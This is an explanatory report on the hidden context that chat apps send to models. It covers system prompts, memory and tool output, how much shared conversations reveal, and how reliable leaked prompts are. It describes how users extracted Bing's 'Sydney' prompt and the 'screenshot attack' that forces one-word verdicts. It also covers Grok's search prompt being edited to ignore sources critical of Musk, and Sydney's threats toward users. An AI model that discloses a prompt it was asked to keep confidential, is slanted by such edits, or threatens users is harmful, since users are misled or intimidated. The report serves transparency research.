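# Hidden context in chat apps and what shared conversations show about a model

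## What does a chat app send to the model, and how much of it does a shared conversation show?

A chat app is a consumer product for conversing with a large language model. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People tend to use one name for both the app and the model. The model is a trained network that turns an input text into a reply. The app is ordinary software that adds a good deal of other text to what the user typed, sends it all to the model and displays the reply. The context of a reply is all the text and files the model receives for it.

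Users often post their conversations as screenshots or shared links (web pages on which the app displays a copy of the chat), and many of these posts include a claim about the model, such as that it flatters people or has a political slant. Readers see only the user's messages and the model's replies. Anything else in the context is hidden context, and readers usually can't tell how much of it there was.

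### Why the app sends everything again each time

When the user presses Enter, the app makes a call to the model, which is one request that gets one reply. The model keeps nothing between calls. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), a paper on chat histories that users can edit, describes most chat systems as stateless between turns, meaning that the conversation history is their only memory and the app sends it with every new question.

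Developers who call a model directly, without the consumer app, have to do this resending themselves. They work through an API, an interface for programs, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells them to send the full history every time. In the guide's examples a bare greeting comes to 12 tokens, while a greeting, a reply and a follow-up question come to 30. (A token is the unit in which models process text, roughly four characters of English.)

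Real conversations grow much faster than that. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from public share pages and counted an average of 135 tokens per user message and 1,115 per reply. At those averages, each exchange adds about 1,250 tokens, so the tenth request in a chat includes about 11,250 tokens of earlier conversation.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) had to work around statelessness when they built another collection, *WildChat*. They ran a free chat service and logged 2,713,695 turns, each with its own copy of everything before it. The model had received these turns as separate documents, some of which began the same way. To work out which turns belonged together, the researchers compared the copied histories, internet addresses and browser details, and ended up with 1,054,528 conversations.

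Anthropic is testing a partial exception called "message threads", in which the API stores the conversation so that the developer sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. This moves the storage from the developer's program to Anthropic's servers but doesn't give the model a memory.

A reply can draw only on what the model learned in training and what is in the context. If a reply mentions the user's dog by name, and nobody mentioned the dog in this chat, then either a program added the name to the context or, much less likely, the model guessed it.

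Whoever assembles the request also decides what it includes as the conversation so far. Anthropic points out that a developer can write the earlier replies in a request instead of using ones from Claude. A developer can also write the first words of the reply that Claude is about to give. In one of the guide's examples, the request ends partway through an answer to a multiple-choice question, and Claude supplies a single letter. Several recent Claude models also accept a new system instruction in the middle of a conversation, with the same authority as the instructions at the top. These options are open to the app's maker but not to someone typing into the app. The maker can use a mid-conversation instruction to add a reminder, a piece of text that need not appear on the user's screen.

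### One request, layer by layer

The following request is invented, as are most of its token counts, though a few are based on published figures. Suppose a user with a paid account has been asking a chat app about opening a bakery. After two exchanges, the user sends a third message, a paragraph that describes their savings, the rent on a shop and their steady job at a hospital, and ends by asking whether to resign. The app runs a web search, and the reply is an enthusiastic yes.

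The blog post *How ChatGPT stores memories about you* relays an article by Manthan Gupta, an outsider, on the order of ChatGPT's layers. Gupta lists seven parts: system instructions, developer instructions, session details, long-term facts about the user, a summary of recent chats, the messages of the current chat, and the latest message. OpenAI's help pages confirm that custom instructions and memory exist as layers but give no order. The bakery request roughly follows Gupta's list, with tools added.

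The system prompt, which contains the app maker's instructions, comes first. Here it takes 2,500 tokens and covers tone, formatting and subjects that call for care. Next come the tool descriptions, which list the programs the model can call (a web search, a file reader, a calendar) and the exact form each call must take. They take 4,000 tokens because each tool needs its own instructions, and the app sends them whether or not any tool is used. The session details take only 150 tokens and give the date, time zone, device type and subscription. Without a line giving the date, the model could only guess it.

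The custom instructions come next. These are standing directions that a user writes once in the settings. The bakery user wrote 1,200 characters, about 300 tokens, some months ago and has half forgotten them. The user asked for short, direct answers, no hedging, and encouragement when a plan is bold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the larger ones, so the maximum in ChatGPT is roughly 375 or 1,250 tokens.

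Memory, which brings in information from past chats or connected sources, takes 900 tokens in the example. It includes a note that the user has twice put off leaving the hospital and regretted it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. The software developer Simon Willison, reporting an investigation by Johann Rehberger, describes one form of memory in which ChatGPT inserted a detailed summary of earlier conversations at the start of every new chat.

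Next are the earlier turns, two exchanges at the ShareChat average, so 2,500 tokens, and the new message at 135.

The tool output comes last and requires an extra call to the model. The model receives everything up to this point and produces a search request instead of an answer. The app runs the search, appends the results to the context and calls the model again. In the example, the results are extracts from five web pages about people who left their jobs to open bakeries, 5,000 tokens in all. Memory can also affect the search. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use memory to word a search query, for example by using a remembered diet to narrow a restaurant search. In the same way, a note about the user's regrets could bias the search towards success stories before the model begins its answer.

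| Layer | Supplied by | Tokens | On a shared link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the app's maker | 2,500 | no |
| Tool descriptions | the app's maker | 4,000 | no |
| Session details | the app | 150 | no |
| Custom instructions | the user, in settings | 300 | no |
| Memory | the app, from earlier chats and other sources | 900 | no |
| Earlier turns | the user and the model | 2,500 | yes |
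| New message | the user | 135 | yes |
| Tool output | the search program | 5,000 | at most as citations |
| Total | | 15,485 | 2,635 |

A link to the whole chat shows a reader 17% of what the model received, and a screenshot of only the last question and its answer shows under 1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the length of the chat. The first five layers always total 7,850 tokens, so the visible part is under 2% on the first message of a new chat with no search and about 15% on the second. After twenty average exchanges, it would be about 76%. Very long conversations are mostly visible, but they aren't typical of what people share, since the median conversation in ShareChat has two turns. The averages are also rough. A few enormous pasted documents raise the mean length of a user message (the standard deviation is over thirteen times the mean), and Yan and colleagues counted tokens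 with Llama 2's tokenizer; another model's would give somewhat different numbers. Images would change the percentages too, since in Anthropic's example one image with a six-word question uses 1,030 tokens.

A token count also measures length, not influence. The 4,000 tokens on how to call a calendar tool probably didn't affect the bakery answer, but the 300-token request for encouragement may have changed it a lot.

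### What each way of sharing keeps

OpenAI explains how shared links treat two of the layers, custom instructions and memory. According to its page on custom instructions, viewers of a shared link do not get the sharer's instructions. When ChatGPT has drawn on personal context, a list headed "Sources" may appear under the reply and name the past chat, file or email that contributed. OpenAI leaves this list out of shared links and warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped a reply.

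A shared link may also leave out part of the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can limit a link to a single response, which hides the earlier turns. A link from a personal account leaves out messages added later until the user updates it, while a link inside a company workspace can include them. Images and uploaded files can appear on the page. For scheduled tasks, which are prompts that ChatGPT runs at set times, OpenAI gives a full list of what sharing leaves out, including saved memories, custom instructions, chat history and data from connected apps, but it gives no such list for conversations.

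By contrast, a shared snapshot of a Claude chat leaves out attached files, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. It also leaves out the raw data that Claude fetched through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, which connects outside programs to a model). It includes all messages up to the moment of sharing and any artifacts, which are documents or small programs that Claude produces alongside the chat. If Claude summarises an attached contract, the reader therefore sees the summary but can't check it against the contract. Anything Claude repeated from these sources in a reply remains visible, and Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that this includes figures from a user's linked finance accounts. A user can also invite named people by email, in which case colleagues in the same organisation can see attached files, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific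 people*. None of the three articles mentions the system prompt, the user's standing preferences or memory.

Gemini's public links can show one prompt with its response or the entire chat, and readers can see and download an image that the user uploaded. A Gem is a version of Gemini with a user's custom instructions. Someone who shares a Gem chat can choose to publish those instructions too, an option that the other three companies do not describe. The Gem's name appears either way, so the reader at least knows that there were instructions. Google does not state what happens to information that Gemini holds from past chats or saved preferences. Google (2026) keeps public links off for organisations that use Google Workspace unless an administrator turns them on.

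xAI has published less. In its consumer FAQ, xAI (2025) explains how to create a Grok share link and how to revoke it, and warns that search engines may index the page if the user posts the link publicly. It doesn't set out what the page contains. The same FAQ mentions that a user can let Grok personalise its replies with data from the social network X, which is another possible layer of hidden context.

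Yan and colleagues wrote a program for each of five apps (the four above and Perplexity, a search-based one) to extract data from their share pages. As of 2025, Grok's pages contained the text, the cited sources, the thinking blocks (intermediate reasoning that the app displays), the time of each turn and the model version. ChatGPT's pages included times and the model version, Gemini's only the version, and Claude's thinking blocks and artifacts but no version. Their list of extracted data has no field for a system prompt, custom instructions or memory on any platform. This is good evidence that the pages didn't display these layers, but not quite proof, since the researchers may not have listed everything on the page, and app makers often redesign these pages.

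The table compares these rules with screenshots and ChatGPT's data export. "Not stated" means that the company's help pages on sharing don't cover the point. The entries on model versions, and most of the row on Grok, come from Yan and colleagues.

| Way of sharing | Conversation | Files and images | Standing instructions | Memory | Tool output | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT link | whole chat or one reply | can appear | no | no list of sources | not stated | yes |
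| Claude link | all messages so far, with artifacts | no attached files | not stated | not stated | no raw MCP data | no |
| Gemini link | whole chat or one exchange | uploaded images | a Gem's, if the sharer chooses | not stated | not stated | yes |
| Grok link | text and thinking blocks | not stated | not stated | not stated | cited sources | yes |
| Screenshot | what was on the screen | if on the screen | no | list of sources, if on the screen | citations, if on the screen | if on the screen |
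| ChatGPT data export | saved chats, with discarded branches | yes | yes | in part | in part | yes |

Screenshots are in most respects the weakest kind of record, because the poster chooses where to crop and anyone can alter an image. But a screenshot can capture ChatGPT's list of memory sources, which appears on the user's own screen and never on the shared page.

The data export, a private file that account holders can request from OpenAI, contains much more than a shared conversation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their data under European privacy law and donate it. The files held the conversations with the time and model of each message, a list of shared conversations, the user's ratings of replies, and uploaded and generated files. OpenAI confirms that the export also includes custom instructions.

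Such a file also contains messages that the app never displayed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs that participants provided, explains that ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree. Regenerating a reply or editing an earlier message creates a branch, so the export can show that a striking reply was the fifth attempt. Some entries in the tree, typically system, tool and context messages, carry a flag that hides them from the conversation. The study notes that these hidden messages can influence the visible reply.

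Even so, an export doesn't include the full context. A hidden "system" entry doesn't guarantee that the file contains OpenAI's entire system prompt, and Karnam and colleagues' inventory doesn't list a system prompt. OpenAI states in one place that an edit to custom instructions takes effect immediately in all chats, including existing ones, and in another that it affects only future conversations. If the first is right, early and late replies in the same chat may have been generated under different instructions.

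### What the public datasets record

Researchers rely on large collections of real chats to study how models behave in ordinary use. These collections include almost none of the hidden context, for reasons that vary by collection.

ShareGPT, one of the oldest collections of shared conversations, holds 94,145 of them, according to Zhao and colleagues. ChatGPT users chose which conversations to submit through a browser extension. Karnam and colleagues object that it captures isolated exchanges and doesn't show how the same person otherwise used ChatGPT. This makes it an especially poor source on memory, because it lacks the other chats that ChatGPT's memory of a user would have drawn on.

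WildChat contains a million chats from two chatbots that Zhao and colleagues built on OpenAI's API, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. People could use the chatbots for free in return for their transcripts. The chats are labelled "ChatGPT interaction logs" in the paper's subtitle, but they did not come from the ChatGPT app and did not include its system prompt. Users had no accounts, so ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory were also absent. The dataset records some things that a share page lacks, such as the user's country, state and browser language settings, but these describe the user rather than what the model received. Having less hidden context to miss is useful for studying the model, but it also makes WildChat weak evidence about what the ChatGPT app does.

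ShareChat's conversations come from the real apps, and the dataset has the same limits as their share pages. ShareChat also warns of self-selection, because people share the chats they consider worth sharing.

Shared conversations can lose even material that was visible to the user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used ShareChat and a larger release of WildChat to study 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The model's answer appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these cases, and an explicit web address appeared in 1.33%. Biswas and Lin describe the gap as one between claims of grounding and the support that the record *preserved*, and the two collections preserve different parts of the interface. A transcript looks the same whether the model received a search result whose link the dataset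 lost or received nothing and appealed to an authority anyway, so the figures don't establish that the models were nearly always bluffing.

In companion apps, users design the character they talk to, so the configuration missing from a transcript is arguably the most important part of the context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed 145 conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. The transcripts didn't include the configurations that users or the platforms had set, so the results for Character.AI are averages over an unknown mix of personas, as the paper acknowledges. An accommodating reply might reflect the platform's model or a character whose creator had described it as endlessly agreeable. The paper pairs these conversations with 386 transcripts from a controlled study, in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot on GPT-4.1 with a minimal system prompt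 and a memory that lasted across sessions. The researchers knew the set-up in that study, but the setting was less natural.

Donated exports come closest to recording hidden context. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used part of Karnam and colleagues' data to study what ChatGPT stores about its users as memory, which no collection of share pages would have allowed. But researchers don't always keep everything in an export. The study of delusional spirals removed the hidden entries before its analysis and followed a single branch of each conversation tree. That is sensible for describing what passed between the person and the chatbot, but it discards some of the best evidence of why the chatbot replied as it did.

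### Hidden context as a confound

A confound is an unrecorded cause that could explain a result which observers credit to something else. Someone who posts the bakery reply as proof that the model gives reckless advice is crediting the reply to the model. But the instruction to encourage bold plans, the note about past regrets, or the five success stories from the search could have produced it, even if the same model would have urged caution to a user with no instructions and no history. Any layer of the context that could have changed the reply is a confound for someone who can't see that layer. The sharer can open the settings and read the custom instructions, but a reader of the link can't, and usually neither of them can see the system prompt. The model might also have encouraged the bakery plan with nothing in the context except the question. The shared page would look the same either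 way, so a reader can't tell from the page alone whether the hidden context caused the reply.

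## What do system prompts say, and how complete are the published and leaked versions?

The system prompt is the easiest layer of hidden context for an outsider to look up. Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt for its Claude apps and keeps the old entries online, and public collections of leaked prompts also cover other apps. Readers can use these texts to check whether a surprising reply follows an instruction, if the texts are genuine and reasonably complete.

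Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. A history of it, *evolution of claude system prompts*, describes the first entry for the small model Claude Haiku 3 as one sentence. The prompts have become much longer since then. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, the entry of 9 November 2026 is roughly 4,000 words long, about twice the length of the system prompt in the bakery example.

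### What Anthropic tells Claude

The Opus 5 prompt begins with the model's name, a list of other Claude models and the products that include them. Claude relies on the prompt for some of these facts. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, and it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. The app's prompt included the exact version, so a screenshot in which Claude correctly names its version is weak evidence that the model knows anything about itself.

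The same part of the prompt has a notice about Anthropic's suspension of two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of US export controls. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic explains the episode in the prompt and instructs the model to confirm the facts plainly and treat the export controls like any other political topic, without personal opinions. Willison (2026) had already quoted the notice in August. Someone who asks Opus 5 about the suspension with web search off will get an informed and rather diplomatic answer. They could mistakenly conclude that the model learned about the suspension in training, or that it is being diplomatic out of loyalty to Anthropic.

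The knowledge cutoff that Claude reports is also in the prompt, and it may differ from the date its training data ends. For Claude 4, Willison found January 2025 in the prompt and March 2025 in Anthropic's table of models. He guesses that the earlier date keeps Claude from answering confidently about months that its training data covered poorly. Anthropic tells Opus 5 not to confirm or deny events after its cutoff that it can't look up. A user who mentions last week's election result and gets a noncommittal reply could easily post the reply as an example of political evasion.

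A model can also seem biased because it lacks a recent fact. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise deny this, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that Trump's claims to have won the 2020 election were false. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

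Instructions on tone are the most likely to be mistaken for the model's personality. Anthropic asks Opus 5 to be warm and brief, to ask at most one question per reply, and to avoid asides between dashes and sentences built on "not X, but Y". It also bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic's older archive page, *System prompts*, shows that in 2025 the company told Claude Opus 4.1 never to open a reply by praising the user's question. Anyone who compared chatbots that autumn and found Opus 4.1 free of flattery was seeing the effect of that instruction as well as the model's own tendencies.

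Some rules affect what Claude will answer. On legal and financial questions, Opus 5 should give facts rather than confident recommendations. If the bakery user had been talking to Claude, this rule would have conflicted with their own instruction to encourage bold plans, and a cautious answer might have come from Anthropic's wording. When a parent asks about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine, Claude should look up the product label. With search off, it gives no number from memory and refers the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. A reader might conclude that the model doesn't know the dose, but the chat doesn't show that. Claude also declines to write malicious code and can explain that this is a rule of the claude.ai app, which doesn't permit it "even for legitimate purposes".

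When Anthropic evaluated Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single questions and longer conversations, compared with the API without a system prompt. So a refusal in the app doesn't show that the model would have refused without the system prompt.

**Politics.** Anthropic tells Claude to treat a request for a persuasive essay as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and to end with opposing views, even when Claude agrees with the position. Claude may keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, though it needn't deny having any. The November entry for Opus 5 is much more detailed. If a user asks who a politician is, Claude describes their record and doesn't volunteer criticism or praise. If a user asks for help with voting, Claude can name candidates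 who fit the user's views, but it never names a party or fills out a ballot. So when someone asks which party suits them and gets a list of candidates, Claude is following its instructions closely, though it may seem timid or appear to be hiding a preference.

With Opus 4.7, in April 2026, Anthropic added a rule for users who demand a yes, a no or a single word on a contested issue or person. Claude may decline the short form, give a longer answer and explain why, but it may also still answer "yes". Willison reads the rule as protection against what he calls a popular "screenshot attack", in which someone forces a one-word verdict out of a model and posts it. Anthropic's text doesn't mention screenshots, but his inference seems good, since the even-handedness section in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) already covered most other political requests but not this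 one. If Claude refuses to say whether some dictator was evil, the refusal may reflect the rule rather than any reluctance to condemn dictators.

The instructions about Claude's own nature have changed the most. In 2025 Anthropic told Opus 4.1 to answer harmless questions about its preferences as if they were hypothetical, and not to mention that it was doing so. If a user posted Claude's answer about its favourite book, it would therefore look more like a sincere report than it was. Anthropic also told the model to treat its consciousness as an open question, to redirect questions about its feelings towards its observable behaviour, and to avoid using words such as "feeling" and "caring about" in the first person.

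None of these lines appears in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the same page. If a user in October 2025 had asked Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 whether they had feelings, and Opus had answered in terms of information processing while Sonnet speculated freely, the difference could have come from the models, the prompts or both. In November, Anthropic wrote into the Opus 4.5 prompt that Claude deserves respectful engagement and can insist on kindness from a rude user. It added the same lines for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November (Willison, 2025). If Claude stood up for its dignity the next day, it may have been repeating its prompt. The current Opus 5 entry still includes the point about respect but has no rules on how to discuss consciousness or feelings.

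Different Claude models can also have different instructions on the same day. The table compares the 9 November 2026 entries for Opus 5 with those in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026).

| Instruction | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | none | "genuinely", "honestly", "actually" | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
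| Emojis | only if the user asks or has just used one | only if the user asks or has just used one | no rule |
| Terms of endearment | no rule | only if the user asks | no rule |
| Declining one-word answers on contested issues | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Detailed rules on politicians and voting | no | no | yes |
| Blaming the system prompt for its behaviour | no rule | not allowed | no rule |

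If a researcher tested these three models in the app and found that Opus 5 discussed politicians more neutrally, part of the difference might disappear over the API. The last row matters especially for shared conversations, because an Opus 4.8 reply that doesn't mention its system prompt may still have followed it closely. Anthropic's reason for the instruction in that row is that users can't see the system prompt, so remarks about it confuse them and replace Claude's actual reasoning with an appeal to hidden rules.

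### What changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. The two models had different system prompts in the app, so users who compared them there were comparing the prompts as well as the models.

The longest addition is about copyright. Under the new rules, Claude does not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, except for songs and poems first published before 1929. It also does not draw known characters, even in code. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts the timing was a coincidence, since news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

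These rules come with a worked example. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request and got a reply in almost the same words, including the axolotl. This was one test, but the match is too specific to be a coincidence. Someone who saw only the shared chat would probably have thought the model came up with the axolotl itself.

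Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian page that also contains the prompt in English, tells Claude to avoid bullet points and heavy formatting in most replies. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) loosens this rule to allow lists when they help with clarity, but says friendly or emotional chats should have no formatting. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complains that Fable 5 packed short, curt points into dense paragraphs, and blames this partly on the old rule. That is plausible, though Breunig doesn't report running the model without that rule. The Fable 5.1 prompt also has a new rule to refer users who ask about illegal drugs to established harm-reduction websites, and it names three, so a recommendation of one of those sites isn't the model's own judgement of which sources are reliable.

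Anthropic also removed a paragraph about dependence. In the Fable 5 prompt, Claude did not want to foster over-reliance on itself. It was never to thank someone merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or say it wanted them to, and it was to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. The Fable 5.1 prompt omits all of this but keeps a narrower rule that Claude should not try to hold on to a user who is ready to leave.

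Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion. The charitable explanation Breunig offers is that the lines made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and the uncharitable one is that they reduced use of the app. Anthropic might also have trained the behaviour into the new model, so that the prompt no longer needed the lines. Nobody outside the company can tell from the text alone which explanation is right.

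If a lonely user posts a Fable 5.1 reply that ends by inviting them to come back and talk any time, readers might well conclude that the new model is clingier than the old one. Testing this would require an ablation, which means removing one part of the input and rerunning the model to see what that part caused. Someone would have to run both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with and without the deleted paragraph. Comparing shared chats from before and after September can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the difference, because both changed at the same time.

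Sometimes the system prompt changes while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) has entries dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. Two screenshots labelled "Opus 5" may therefore come from chats with different system prompts. A reader who knows the date of a chat can look up the entry in force at the time.

### What the published text leaves out

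Anthropic now says that its archive of system prompts is incomplete. In the current introduction to *System prompts*, it explains that the archive has one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search on, use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic also notes that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API. An earlier introduction didn't mention unpublished versions, so even a careful reader could have assumed the published prompt was complete.

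This is a large exception because many people leave web search on. The bakery conversation used web search, so if it had been with Claude, the published version would not have covered it.

Willison had complained about the gaps since May 2025, when a copy of the Claude 4 prompt leaked. The leaked copy began with the published text and continued with instructions for tools, including 6,471 tokens on web search. In the bakery example, all the tool descriptions together took up only 4,000 tokens, so the hidden share of a real request can be much larger. In April 2026, Claude gave him a list of 23 tools whose descriptions Anthropic had not published, including tools for weather, maps, recipes, sports data and past chats.

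The published prompts leave out rules about behaviour as well as technical detail. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a comparison of two leaked prompts, has a section headed "search_first" that requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even when it is confident of the answer. The published prompts instead have Claude answer from memory, warn that things may have changed and suggest turning search on. A user could therefore see the same model, on the same day, hedge about who holds an office with search off and check everything with search on.

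Breunig's leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt covers memory, with a long list of which financial details Claude may store. Rent payments and savings goals are allowed, but income and debts are not. The instructions on how much to search also changed. Fable 5 had a scale, from one tool call for a single fact to between five and ten for deeper research, while Fable 5.1 is to use as many as it needs. A user who noticed the new model searching more or less could not trace the difference to this edit using the official archive.

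Claude can end a chat with an abusive user, and the Fable 5 prompt instructed it to give a single warning first. The published Fable 5.1 prompt omits that passage, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1, it described a detailed procedure in which it tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a warning, and only then ends the chat. Claude said this procedure came from one of several blocks that the app adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Anthropic's notice confirms that unpublished versions exist but doesn't mention this procedure, so Willison had only the model's word for the details.

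Missing layers can also make a rule look newer than it is. In the archive, the ban on song lyrics looks new in September 2026, but the search instructions that leaked in May 2025 already told Claude never to quote song lyrics in any form. They included an example in which a parent asks for a verse of "Let It Go" for a birthday party. The rule therefore already existed in some chats, and Anthropic may have moved or extended it in 2026 rather than invented it.

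A reader checking a shared chat can therefore learn something from a match with the published prompt. For example, if Claude declines to give a one-word verdict, the reader can find the rule for that in the prompt. Finding no matching rule is much weaker evidence, because the relevant line may be in a block that Anthropic hasn't released. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

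### Which companies disclose their prompts

Even so, Anthropic discloses more than most AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight companies in November 2025. It found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The other two were Anthropic and xAI. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after two incidents with unauthorised changes.

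| Company | Consumer system prompts public in November 2025? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | core prompts for the Claude apps, with dated changes, but no tool descriptions |
| xAI | prompts for Grok on its website and on X, plus text that it adds to API requests |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | no |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | no |

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish prompts for its chat products. He either overlooked xAI or used a stricter standard than the institute's. Either way, a reader of a shared ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI conversation had no officially published prompt to check it against.

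Official disclosure rules are mostly about informing governments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI law, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to write a report on each of their most capable models. As the institute quotes Measure 7.1, the report should explain how the company intends the model to operate, "including by [...] providing the system prompt". The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the measure doesn't give users a copy. The measure also refers to "the" system prompt, which doesn't fit well with apps that assemble a different one depending on the features in use.

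President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in US federal agencies covers purchasing. Vendors must be open about any ideological judgements built into a model. They can comply by giving the government the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, so they don't have to disclose the system prompt itself.

### When to believe a leaked prompt

For most apps, the only available text is a leaked one. In the best-known early case, Microsoft launched a chat mode in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, posted what appeared to be its instructions. They included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same list by a different method. Microsoft then confirmed to the news site The Verge that the rules were genuine and that it was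 still adjusting them.

That month, users also posted conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for someone or made threats, and "Sydney" became the popular name for a personality supposedly hidden inside the model. The name came from the prompt, but the outbursts are harder to attribute to it, because the leaked rules included no instructions to behave that way. A genuine leak can therefore be evidence that a behaviour came from the model itself, as well as evidence that it came from the prompt.

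Leaks are now routine. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* draws on a public GitHub collection that more than 55,000 users have starred (bookmarked), and Breunig used the same collection. That popularity doesn't show that the prompts are accurate, and text that comes out of a model needs particular care.

A model recites its system prompt the same way it writes any other reply, one token at a time. Models are good at copying text from their context, but the copy may not be exact. A model may shorten a long passage, merge two rules, or stop early and add a plausible ending. It may also invent the whole prompt. Models have probably read many published and leaked prompts in training, so even for an app that has no prompt, they could write one with the right headings and tone. A reader could not tell from the text alone that it was invented.

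Agreement between separate extractions is some evidence that the text is real, because an invented text tends to come out differently each time. Von Hagen's copy was valuable for this reason. But the copies have to be independent, and often nobody can tell whether they are. Two pages on different Claude models, *Claude Opus 4.6* and *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, share an identical sentence about Claude operating in a chat interface run by Anthropic. The published Opus 4.7 entry of November 2026 doesn't contain it. Two people may have each obtained the sentence from Claude, or both pages may have copied it from one collection, in which case the agreement shows very little. Disagreement doesn't prove that a copy is wrong, because two accurate copies can differ if the users had different features turned on or the company edited the prompt between extractions.

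When an official text exists, a match with it is stronger evidence that a leak is accurate. The passages on lists, banned words and self-harm that Breunig quotes from the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt match Anthropic's page word for word. The product details in *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, a forum thread, also match the published Fable 5 prompt. Such matches make it more likely that the unpublished parts of the same copies are accurate too, but they don't prove it, since a forger could paste the official text at the top and write the rest. A leak that appeared before the official version it matches can't have copied it.

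Dates in the text can also help show that a leaked prompt is real. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice about the June suspension, which describes events after the model's knowledge cutoff. If a leaked copy contains that notice and the chat that produced it used no web search, the model is very unlikely to have made it up from its training. This shows that the model was given real text, but it may not have copied every line correctly.

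Confirmation from the maker would settle most of these doubts, but it is rare and usually partial. Microsoft confirmed Sydney's rules but said the list was still changing. Anthropic confirms in its notice that there are versions for chats with search. That makes the leaked search instructions more believable, but the company hasn't confirmed their wording. Claude's leaked prompts are the easiest to test because there is so much official text to compare them with. For apps whose makers publish nothing, readers have to rely on independent copies and on details the model couldn't have invented.

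## What did the changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 show?

In 2025, xAI blamed three public scandals about its chatbot Grok on text that someone at the company had added to Grok's context. After the third, it also reported experiments to find which lines had caused the problem. Outsiders rarely get that much information about the cause of a strange reply.

People mainly use Grok through a chat app or through a bot on X, the social network that Elon Musk controls along with xAI. Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies publicly. The bot has its own system prompt, so it can behave differently from the app even when both use the same model.

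### February: sources that Grok had to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and the model embarrassed Musk within days. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and Grok put Donald Trump first. xAI quickly added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. Grok also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

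By 23 February, users had found a new line in Grok's search instructions. Fortune (2025) quotes it as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone. He later added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

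The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates this episode to February 2024, which is a year too early and before Grok 3 existed.

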